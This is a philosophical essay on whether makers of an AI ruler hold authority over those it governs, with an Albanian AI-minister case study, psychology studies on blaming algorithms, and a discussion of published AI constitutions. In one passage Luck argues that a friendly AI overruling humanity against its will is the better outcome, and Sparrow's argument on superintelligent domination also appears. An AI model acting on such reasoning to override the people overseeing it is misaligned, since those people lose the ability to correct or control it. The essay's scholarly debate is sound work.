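Winner compared new technologies to legislation and political foundings, which is one reason to accept the premise. He argued that people have by far the most freedom of choice when they first introduce a system. Their choices then become harder to change as equipment, investment and habits build up around the system. Those present at the start therefore decide more than anyone who comes later, and Winner added that people are unequal at that point in both power and awareness.

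Legislators and founders are different kinds of ruler, though. A legislature keeps governing and can amend a bad law the next year. The founders of a state may have fixed its constitution for centuries, but they do not govern the people who live under it now. Winner's comparison shows that makers can do something as important as making law, but not that they continue to rule afterwards.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar makes a stronger claim about systems already in use. He argues that people now deal with one another largely through algorithms, and he calls the power to govern those dealings "intermediary power". A search engine or a social network acts on each user separately and also shapes how users can find, persuade or trade with one another. Lazar treats this as a form of governing, so he asks who is entitled to do it and by what procedure, as well as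 whether the results are good. In the valley, a maker who decided that farmers and townspeople could trade water only through the AI ruler would have intermediary power over every such trade.

A principle from Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* connects makers to residents more directly. As Sharp (2023) explains it in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, if one person controls how a second uses power over a third, the third is subordinate to the first. If a landowner tells the gatekeeper when to open the gate, the farmers downstream are subordinate to the landowner. Kolodny uses the principle to defend democracy, in which citizens together control the officials who govern them. The principle also applies to an AI ruler, because if somebody else controlled the AI, residents would be subordinate to that person even if the AI were impartial.

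Aristotle did not control Alexander, who could ignore anything he had learned. Ordinary teaching is even less like ruling. A pupil may stand below her teacher without having any complaint about it, as Icardi notes in *Relations of Inferiority*, and she eventually leaves school. An AI model can't disregard its training as easily as Alexander could his lessons, although its makers' control over it is far from complete. The more faithfully a ruler carries out its makers' decisions, the less its makers resemble teachers and the stronger the premise that shaping a ruler amounts to ruling.

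### What Pettit and Kolodny require

In *Domination and Subordination*, a draft paper that compares his view with Kolodny's, Pettit (2026) defines domination in terms of interference. A person interferes with someone's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. She dominates him if she can interfere more or less at will in choices that are important for a good life in their society, such as where to live or whom to associate with. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets him speak freely at election time, so that he says what he likes only with her permission.

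Pettit would say that an employer who could fire a worker dominates him even if he is unaware that she could. But she has to be aware of it, because someone who doesn't know that she has the means to interfere is not really able to. She must also have this power already. A farmer whose neighbour could cut off his water this afternoon is under the neighbour's power. If he merely worries that a future neighbour might learn how to do it, he faces a risk, but nobody dominates him yet.

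Pettit describes three powers through which a state could dominate its citizens. It could keep them from leaving, single some of them out for worse treatment, or choose as it pleased among laws that apply to everyone alike. The last, which Pettit calls discretionary power, is the important one for the AI ruler. Much of the appeal of impartiality is that it would protect the residents from being singled out. But the headcount rule and the acreage rule both apply to everyone alike, so a maker who was free to pick either had discretionary power over the whole valley.

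Pettit's remedy is for citizens to share control of the state so equally that the losers have good reason to attribute a decision to "tough luck" rather than to the hostility or indifference of those in charge. A family in a flat might accept the acreage rule as tough luck if they had as much say in making it as the farmers did, but they could hardly do so if the makers had decided it among themselves.

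Kolodny is concerned with inferiority. As Pettit summarises him, one person can stand above another by having power over him, by having more power than he does over third parties, or by getting more respect and service without deserving it. Kolodny calls his imaginary superior and inferior Hyman and Loman. On Pettit's reading, Hyman's greater power makes Loman his inferior only if Hyman exercises it or welcomes having it, or if Loman submits to it, for example by feeling afraid or grateful.

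Many such gaps are harmless, and Kolodny lists factors that "temper" them. A gap matters less if it is brief, covers few matters or is easy to escape, or if the two people also meet as equals in some other relationship. A police officer can order her neighbour to move his car, but they may serve as equals on the school board. The state's power is harder to temper because it covers so much of life and people can't easily escape it. Kolodny therefore adds conditions for officials. Their power must have an impersonal justification, and they must use it only for the reasons that justify it. They must also be subject to their own decisions. Everyone must have an equal opportunity to influence those decisions, and officials must answer to citizens without citizens having to answer to them in the same way. Wilson singles out a further condition, that officials have no more discretion than their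 jobs require. Kolodny leaves open whether a state must meet every condition, including equal influence.

Pettit objects that a powerful person could meet such conditions through goodwill alone. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that, on Kolodny's account, Nora's problem would disappear if Torvald were entirely well disposed towards her and perhaps regretted his power. On Pettit's own account, it would remain until the law changed. The makers of an AI ruler might likewise sincerely dislike their power and promise never to use it. Pettit is describing a rival's view, and admits it is not absolutely clear whether Kolodny means his conditions as ideals for officials or as limits others impose on them. But if goodwill is enough, the residents' standing depends on the makers' characters, which is a poor basis for a constitution.

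Another weak point in Kolodny's view is that, according to Sharp, his book doesn't explain what interest of ours is at stake in not being someone's inferior. In a short summary of the book, Kolodny (2024) presents not being inferior as a value that nothing else explains, and says that the case for it rests on the combined support of many familiar convictions about politics. Someone who felt no unease about a generous maker with unlimited power could therefore reject his theory as well as the premise.

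### Five makers of the same ruler

The other objections to the premise are that makers may be dead, may live under their own rules, or may not have foreseen what their ruler would do, but each applies to only some makers. The table applies both accounts to five imaginary makers of the valley's ruler, which follows the acreage rule in every case. Neither philosopher discussed these cases.

| The maker | Is she the residents' superior (Kolodny)? | Does she dominate them (Pettit)? |
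|---|---|---|
| **Died long ago** | No | No, though she may have done so while she was choosing |
| **Lives under the rule like everyone else** | Less clearly, but this alone does not make her an equal | Yes, if she is still free to choose the rule |
| **Built a ruler that turned out otherwise than planned** | Not through the water rule, unless she learns of the fault and leaves it | Not through the water rule, but perhaps through the risk she imposed |
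| **Can still alter the ruler** | Yes, unless the residents control how she does it | Yes, even if she never does |
| **Has a ruler that quietly favours her** | Probably | Only if the favour gives her a hold over others |

The dead maker is the easiest case, because she can't interfere with anybody's choices and Kolodny's remark that inherited laws don't make the dead anyone's superiors applies to her. But while she was designing the ruler, she may have been free to impose any rule she liked on everyone in the valley. She had power over them then, but only her influence has survived her. The townspeople can still complain that they are short of water. Pettit thinks such a complaint needs no culprit and may be addressed to whoever can put things right, so they should take it to the living people who leave the rule in place.

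A harder version of this case is a maker who sealed the ruler, destroyed the only key and still lives next door. Kolodny counts the brevity of a gap in power as a tempering factor, and hers may have ended when she destroyed the key. But it would be strange to excuse her on that ground when the results are permanent. Her neighbours have good reason to resent what she did, but no reason to fear or flatter her now, because she can no longer help or harm them. It therefore seems wrong to say that she is still their superior.

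The maker who lives under her own rule meets Kolodny's condition that officials' decisions apply to themselves, which gives her a reason not to build a cruel ruler. But living under a rule is different from having a say in it. If she owns 300 acres, the acreage rule suits her. Even if she lives in a flat and gets almost no water, she has decided how much her neighbours must give up for the sake of the crops. Pettit thinks such a condition can help stop a state from singling people out, provided a constitution imposes it. It does little to limit discretionary power, which an absolute monarch keeps even if he pays his own taxes.

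Suppose instead that the maker wanted the ruler to divide water by headcount, but training produced a preference for acreage that nobody noticed. She didn't know she was giving the farms the water, so by Pettit's standard she had no power to do it. But she may have known that training often goes wrong. Pettit counts making a bad consequence of somebody's choice more likely as interference, and exposing people to a known risk of losing their water seems close to that. If she released the ruler knowing there was a one-in-ten chance of a serious fault, she decided that everyone in the valley would take that risk. Her failure to foresee the acreage rule would then be a good defence against the charge that she chose it, but a poor one against the charge that she exercised power over the residents. If she later discovers the fault and can correct it, she is in the position of the maker who can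 still alter the ruler.

That maker fits the premise best. She can change the rule tonight and nobody in the valley can escape the result, so Pettit would say that she dominates the residents even if she never touches the system again. On Kolodny's account, too, she is their superior unless something tempers her power, although on Pettit's reading of Kolodny she might avoid this by sincerely refusing to use or welcome that power. The residents could protect themselves further, without relying on her character, if they had the three kinds of control that, as Wilson describes, Kolodny thinks the people must have over their highest officials. They would need to be able to replace her, overrule her, and give her instructions that she in fact follows, which would make her more like their employee. Most software companies give their users none of these controls, although users can generally stop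 using the product. Sharp points out that a million bondsmen who choose their next master still have a master, so a popular vote on the ruler's values would change the verdict only if residents could hold it again regularly and the makers had to carry out the result.

The maker will often be a company, and the two accounts disagree about companies. Pettit thinks a company can dominate people just as an individual can. Kolodny thinks it makes no sense to rank a person below a company, so he would look for human beings within it. The state, he says, "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people." If one chief executive can order a change to the AI ruler, she is the candidate for the residents' superior. If a change requires seven trustees to agree, no single trustee can do much to the residents, which is why Sharp suggests dividing a government's power among many people. But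 the trustees together could still do whatever they agreed on, and Pettit's account more easily explains why the residents should worry about that.

The last maker benefits from a ruler that breaks every tie in favour of her own household. Such a ruler would fail the swap test, so it would not be impartial, but the residents don't know this. If the favour is fixed and slight, she can't use it to interfere with anyone's choices, so on Pettit's account she doesn't dominate anyone. That changes if the extra water makes her rich enough to gain power over neighbours who depend on her for work.

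On Kolodny's account, the favour itself is objectionable. Kolodny imagines a law under which the announced punishments for assaults on white people are harsher and more condemnatory than those for assaults on Black people. He stipulates that both punishments deter attackers equally well, so the law leaves nobody with less power. The difference in status is still objectionable. A ruler that always puts one household first seems objectionable for a similar reason, though nobody has announced that it does so.

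The secrecy makes this case difficult if people must notice the gap to be inferiors, as Pettit says they must on Kolodny's view. But Valliere, in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, cites a passage in Kolodny's book for a different point, that people who discovered they had unknowingly been someone's inferiors might well complain about the time before the discovery too. That seems right about the valley, where a resident who learned that the ruler had put her second for ten years would think the wrong began before she found out.

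The fourth premise is therefore true of makers who can still change how the ruler settles disputes without having to answer to anyone, but not of everyone who ever settled such a dispute by design. The makers who died or destroyed their key may once have been the residents' superiors, but they no longer are. The maker who secretly profits may be the residents' superior, but her privileges would make her so even if someone else had designed the ruler.

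### Tool or agent

Residents ruled by an advanced AI may have a superior whether the AI is a tool or an agent. If it is a tool, the obvious candidates are the people who control it. Makers who can still alter the AI might reply that it is nobody's instrument, since it makes its own decisions, and that the AI is therefore the one governing. But this may only replace a human superior with one that is not human.

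Sparrow argues that even a kind superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field, would be a master. He begins with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow, relying on Pettit's earlier work on domination, replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets, because a dog has the run of the house only as long as its owner allows.

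Sparrow considers several ways a superintelligence might leave people free. It might interfere only for their own good, but a benevolent dictator does that too. It might ask people what they want and act as an executive that carries out their decisions. Sparrow finds some merit in this, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if people can check it when they are not convinced by the reasons given for its use, in the last resort by overthrowing whoever holds it. A superintelligence could defeat any such attempt. Its makers might also guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, but Sparrow answers that people would still be at its mercy if it could harm them should it want to. Only an AI incapable of acting against human interests would leave people free, and he doubts both that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence and that something so limited would still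 be an agent.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would give people grounds to wish God did not exist, since God could also interfere with their choices and they could not overthrow him. Luck also questions the point about agency. A decent person may be unable to want to torture a child for fun, but she is still an agent.

Luck argues mainly from an imagined future in which humanity grows so corrupt and fearful that it decides to attack any alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one version, a friendly AI can't act against human interests, and the attack goes ahead. In another, the AI can overrule people and stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better even though the AI dominates humanity, and concludes that people should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could dominate them for the right reasons.

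This is a good reply to the claim that domination is always worse than the alternatives. It doesn't support the view that the friendly AI would be no master at all, because Luck accepts that people would lose some freedom to it and argues that the loss might be worth it. He also isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent. The fourth premise doesn't depend on this question, because it is only the claim that certain people have authority, whether or not they should.

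Whether the AI itself could be the residents' superior depends on the account. For Pettit, a system is an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of them. An AI ruler would easily meet this low standard. It would also have to know what it was able to do to people, and presumably it would if it could predict the effect of closing a gate. On Kolodny's account, which ranks only natural persons, the AI would be nobody's superior. That seems right for a photocopier but is less convincing for a system that residents petition, flatter and fear, because those are among the responses that, on Pettit's summary, Kolodny counts as submission.

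Both the AI and its makers could have power over the residents, just as a colonial governor and the distant king he takes orders from both have real power over the people of the colony. How much each has depends on how closely the king controls the governor. The king effectively rules the colonists if the governor asks him for instructions about everything, but the governor mostly rules them if letters take six months to arrive and the king rarely reads them.

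In the same way, makers who controlled every decision of the AI ruler would be using it as a tool, and the residents would be under the makers' power. If the makers had lost all control of the AI, the residents would be under its power instead, at least on Pettit's view. Between these extremes, the AI would settle most disputes by its own judgement while the makers kept the ability to retrain it or shut it down. A maker could then truthfully tell the residents that the AI had made this week's decision about water itself, but she would be wrong to suggest that they were free of her, since she could replace the AI next week.

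The dilemma does not cover every case. If the valley's ruler is a simple program that mechanically follows the acreage rule, and nobody alive can change it, then no person controls it and it has no will of its own. Kolodny says that it is hard to make sense of domination without "some person, group, or thing that dominates," and this program seems no better a candidate than a dam or a drought. The residents would have no master, but they would also have nobody to ask for more water, and they might get less of it than under a bad master.

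## How an impartial appearance can hide who decides

A maker who can still alter the dry valley's ruler has authority over the residents whether or not they have heard of her. The argument's last premise is that calling the ruler impartial keeps the residents from noticing this authority.

Authority can be out of view in three ways:

- Hidden choice: people do not know that anyone made a choice. A child in the valley grows up with the acreage rule and takes it for a fact about reservoirs.
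- Hidden chooser: people know that somebody chose, but not who. The townspeople ask the ministry about the rule, the ministry sends them to a contractor, and the contractor sends them back.
- Disowned choice: people know the choice and the chooser but treat the result as nobody's doing. The council votes for the acreage rule in March, and by August councillors and townspeople alike are blaming the system.

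A choice can be hidden or disowned without anyone intending to deceive, whereas a name usually stays secret because somebody wants it to. If a benefits form rejects people without an address, possibly nobody, including the programmers who wrote it, noticed that this was a choice.

The word "hide" only loosely fits a disowned choice, since nobody lacks any information. But if the townspeople never think of complaining to the council, the councillors are no more accountable to them than anonymous officials would be. Calling a ruler impartial could encourage this, because it makes the ruler's decisions sound like measurements, and people don't think of a measurement as someone's choice.

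### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would deal with public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for state contracts. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) quotes his promise that tenders would be "100% incorruptible." Diella appears on screen as a smiling woman in folk costume. In a prerecorded video shown in parliament, the avatar disclaimed all personal ambitions and interests and promised decisions free of favouritism and nepotism, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. The avatar also said, "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function," but people have to ask about a system's origin to learn about its makers.

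As far as outsiders can tell, Diella has not decided any tenders. In October 2025 an IT specialist, Besmir Semanaj, told DW that it was "just a chatbot" that answered questions on the government's online services portal. Almost a year later, El País reported that the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network had found Diella's role in tenders still unclear. The head of the procurement agency had told the network that the project was still in development. In another video, from November 2026, which 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* transcribes, the avatar claimed more than three million interactions with citizens and help with over 160,000 documents, but described procurement as a future task.

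NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026) reports that Rama said in March 2026 that the reform of procurement through AI should be complete in 2027. According to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*, he has also said that Albanian experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had approved them, and that the government was ready to start building. If the finished system ever judges bids, the people who wrote those specifications may already have decided much of what it will do.

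### The agency behind the avatar

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed and runs Diella, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The agency reports directly to Rama, as Nicole Anliker notes in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung. It also buys the state's digital systems, so it holds many tenders itself.

In December 2025 the director of the agency, AKSHI, and her deputy were put under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises an investigation of the case by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw his appeals against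 more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

No court has ruled on these allegations. In August 2026 IntelliNews reported that prosecutors had brought charges against the director, her deputy and two company owners but had not indicted anyone. By early November the High Court had replaced the director's house arrest with a travel ban and a requirement to report to the police twice a month. She was still under investigation, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

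The allegations do not extend to the avatar, Diella. Its development was not among the suspect tenders, and El País found no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. A story that the AI minister had itself been caught stealing came from a Croatian satirical website and left out the human officials altogether. Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026) recounts that the chairman of Russia's parliament then repeated the story as fact at a meeting that Vladimir Putin attended.

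Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that prosecutors suspect the director and her deputy of favouring certain companies through criteria they set unlawfully. Suppose an official writes a tender for printers that requires eleven years' experience and a warehouse in a certain town, and only one company meets both conditions. An incorruptible evaluator would check every bid impartially and give that company the contract. The evaluation would also pass the swap test, since any other company with the same experience and warehouse would have won.

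This possibility doesn't depend on whether the prosecutors are right. Holod reports that a legal scholar at King's College London worried that Diella's creators could have set its algorithms to let dubious contracts through. But an official who writes the evaluation criteria could favor their cousins without touching the algorithms, even though Diella has no cousins of its own.

### Who answers for Diella

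The presidential decree that appointed the cabinet in September 2025 did not list Diella as a minister. It gave Rama responsibility for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister." El País is therefore only partly right that nobody ever named a specific person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. But the decree does not identify who answers for an individual decision, which a company that loses a tender would want to know. In December 2025, two Albanian civil-society groups, KShH and SCiDEV (2025), concluded that the existing rules on state AI offered technical guidance but no clear legal duties and no mechanism for oversight or liability.

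Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two decrees that concern Diella. The court rejected the request in October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. They held that no technology can create or transfer public powers. They also held that the official or body to whom the law gave a power remains responsible for anything done through AI and cannot use the technology as an excuse.

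The court found only that it could not hear the case on the grounds the opposition had raised, and did not approve the appointment, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out. Two judges dissented, arguing that the provisions were unconstitutional, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

The court's principle works well against officials who disown a choice, because they can no longer say that the system made it. However, it makes the system's user responsible, and someone else may have shaped the system. An official who signs a contract on the AI's recommendation would answer for a criterion that an engineer at AKSHI wrote two years earlier, so the public might blame the wrong person. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist of technology, uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes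 the blame for an automated system that the operator had little control over.

### Gjoni, and checking by hand

In November 2026 Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which is to work alongside Diella on a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he expects people to become convinced in time that there are "rightful winners and deserving losers." Until then, he expects losers to want to check every page, and he said they could because the process would be "manually auditable." Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that he said at the same event that work on the new procurement system was only beginning.

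If the government keeps this promise, it will be a real improvement on a sealed system, because a losing company could discover that the AI had misread its bid. But in the printer tender the company would find no such error, since the evaluator had applied the criteria exactly. To find the fault, it would need to see who proposed the warehouse condition and what reason they gave, and to compare the tender with similar ones. It would also have to feel safe complaining. If prosecutors are right about the kidnapped entrepreneur, somebody knew how much an appeal can reveal and deliberately frightened him out of pursuing one.

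The Diella case shows that a government can claim impartiality for a system years before there is anything to test. It can't show how an AI's decisions hide its makers, since Diella has apparently decided nothing. The avatar did lack interests, as the government claimed, but this was irrelevant because the agency that built it and the prime minister who commissioned it had interests like anyone else.

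The case is weak evidence that the public was fooled. Opposition members shouted the presentation down, reporters wrote about AKSHI, prosecutors investigated its managers, and the court has said who must answer for the system. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, made the more modest complaint to DW that Rama had created "a second center of attention," so that the opposition argued about an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy or programme. People can be distracted in this way even when they know who made the machine.

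### Do people suspect machines less?

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) reports eight studies about companies that discriminated against women in hiring. Participants, who included ordinary online volunteers, a group chosen to resemble the general population, and technology workers, read that either a person or an algorithm had made the decisions. They were less outraged when the discrimination came from an algorithm, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The researchers attributed the difference to people rarely seeing algorithms as motivated by prejudice.

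Some of that difference is reasonable. A manager who despises women has done something worse than a company that failed to check its software, so people may be right to feel less outrage at the company. The result about liability is harder to defend, because the company chose the algorithm and profited from it, and the rejected women lost the same jobs. This comes close to a disowned choice, since participants knew the company had discriminated and still held it less accountable.

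Andrea Bonezzi and Massimiliano Ostinelli studied an earlier step in *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?* (2021). Bigman's participants were told that discrimination had occurred, whereas these participants saw decisions with unequal results for men and women, or for different races, and judged whether the decisions were biased. They were less likely to see bias if an algorithm had decided. The researchers attribute this to a belief that algorithms apply the same rules to everyone regardless of who they are. Members of groups that often face discrimination showed the same pattern. The choice itself stays hidden in this case, because people who see no bias have no reason to ask who put it there. The participants were relying on the swap test, which the hospital algorithm that used cost as a measure of need also passed.

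Other experiments have found that people trust algorithms less than they trust other people. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on forecasts made by an algorithm or a human, such as predictions of how well business students would do. Those who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon found that people considered personnel decisions less fair when an algorithm made them, because they thought it ignored qualities that numbers can't capture.

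This last finding rests on the same belief as Bonezzi and Ostinelli's, though the two seem opposed. In both, people believe that a machine does not take individual differences into account. People worried about prejudice find that reassuring, while people who want their particular merits considered find it insulting. An AI ruler would probably meet both reactions. A townswoman might trust it not to favour the farmers but resent it for ignoring her sick mother.

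Distrust of machines may not lead people to think about the makers, and it would refute the last premise only if it did. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung found in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023) that when a government's algorithm failed, people expected other algorithms to fail too, and that they generalised less from a human official's failure. Someone can conclude that computers are hopeless without considering who made them. The failure may also harm the makers of other systems, who did nothing wrong.

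A human face could make this problem worse. In *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more for wrongdoing. When participants had to rank everyone involved by blame, some of the blame shifted from the company to the AI. When they rated each party separately, they blamed the company as much as before. Diella's face, voice and national costume may therefore affect whom Albanians would blame for a bad tender, though perhaps only when they are looking for a single culprit.

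Makers can also avoid facing their own choices. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could delegate the reporting to a machine by setting a dial between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 per cent were honest. When they had to write explicit rules for the machine, about 75 per cent were honest. People seem to have found it easier to cheat when they could ask for profit without telling the machine to lie.

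Drafting a constitution is very different from playing a die game for small payments, but the makers of an AI ruler would also have to choose between explicit rules and broad goals. A ministry that told its ruler to "get the most value from the water" might starve the town without anyone in the ministry having to propose it.

### Swapping politicians for software

Some people say in surveys that they would welcome an AI government. In 2021 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of British respondents were against. Outside Europe, 75 per cent of Chinese respondents approved and 60 per cent of Americans did not.

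It is hard to know what a yes meant. A Spaniard who is tired of politicians may have said yes to reject them rather than to support an AI. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so most respondents had never used anything like today's models. Somebody who would give a seat to "an AI" might refuse to give it to a particular company's AI, or to one built by an agency that reports to the prime minister. A survey that asked half its respondents about "an AI" and told the other half who built it would measure fairly directly how much support depends on leaving that out.

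### If the makers publish everything

The obvious remedy is for the makers to publish their rules under their own names, so that people can see what was chosen and who chose it. Two leading companies have partly done this with their current models.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and priorities it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse to help any person or small group seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself. To judge legitimacy, Claude is to consider whether people are gaining power by a process widely seen as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check that power, and whether they are acting openly. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out a chain of command in which the company's own rules come first, then instructions from developers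 who build on the model, then those from users.

A reader of the published rules for Claude or ChatGPT can learn that somebody chose how the model treats political controversy, and can argue that they chose badly. She can also compare the rules with the model's behaviour. The company can't call behaviour an accident if the rules prescribe it, and if the model does something the rules forbid, either the training failed or the company has other rules.

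But she can't check everything, because she can read the document but not the examples and ratings that turned it into a model's behaviour. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some models it trains for specialised uses don't fully fit it, so a government department could be using one of the specialised models. The clause about Anthropic itself is especially hard to test. Anyone can send a message claiming to come from Anthropic's leadership and asking for help with a coup, but under the constitution Claude should be suspicious of such claims, so a refusal would show little about what Claude would do if the request were real.

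The company could get round that clause even if Claude obeyed it perfectly. Under the constitution, Claude should also not undermine human oversight. If Anthropic's official processes were engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help, but it should not deceive anyone, sabotage anything, or resist retraining. There is a good reason for these limits, since a model that resisted its makers whenever it judged them wicked would be very dangerous if its judgement were faulty. But they mean that the clause binds only the model. People in charge who wanted help with a coup could train a model without the clause, and only laws, colleagues or outsiders with access could stop them.

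Anthropic's constitution openly gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say where people disagree about safety. It explains that Anthropic has this role because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it has any special wisdom. OpenAI's chain of command likewise states who outranks whom. Both companies disclose their authority in these passages, but disclosure doesn't give readers any more say in the decisions.

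If the makers in the valley carved the acreage rule on the dam with their names beneath it, the townspeople would know that the rule was a choice and who had made it. The last premise would then be false of them, unless they went on treating their dry taps as nobody's doing. But the makers could still change the rule without asking anyone. Kings put their faces on coins, and their subjects knew exactly who ruled them. The names would be useful mainly if the townspeople could act on them, for example by taking the makers to court, voting them out, or making them explain in public why a field should count for more than a family.
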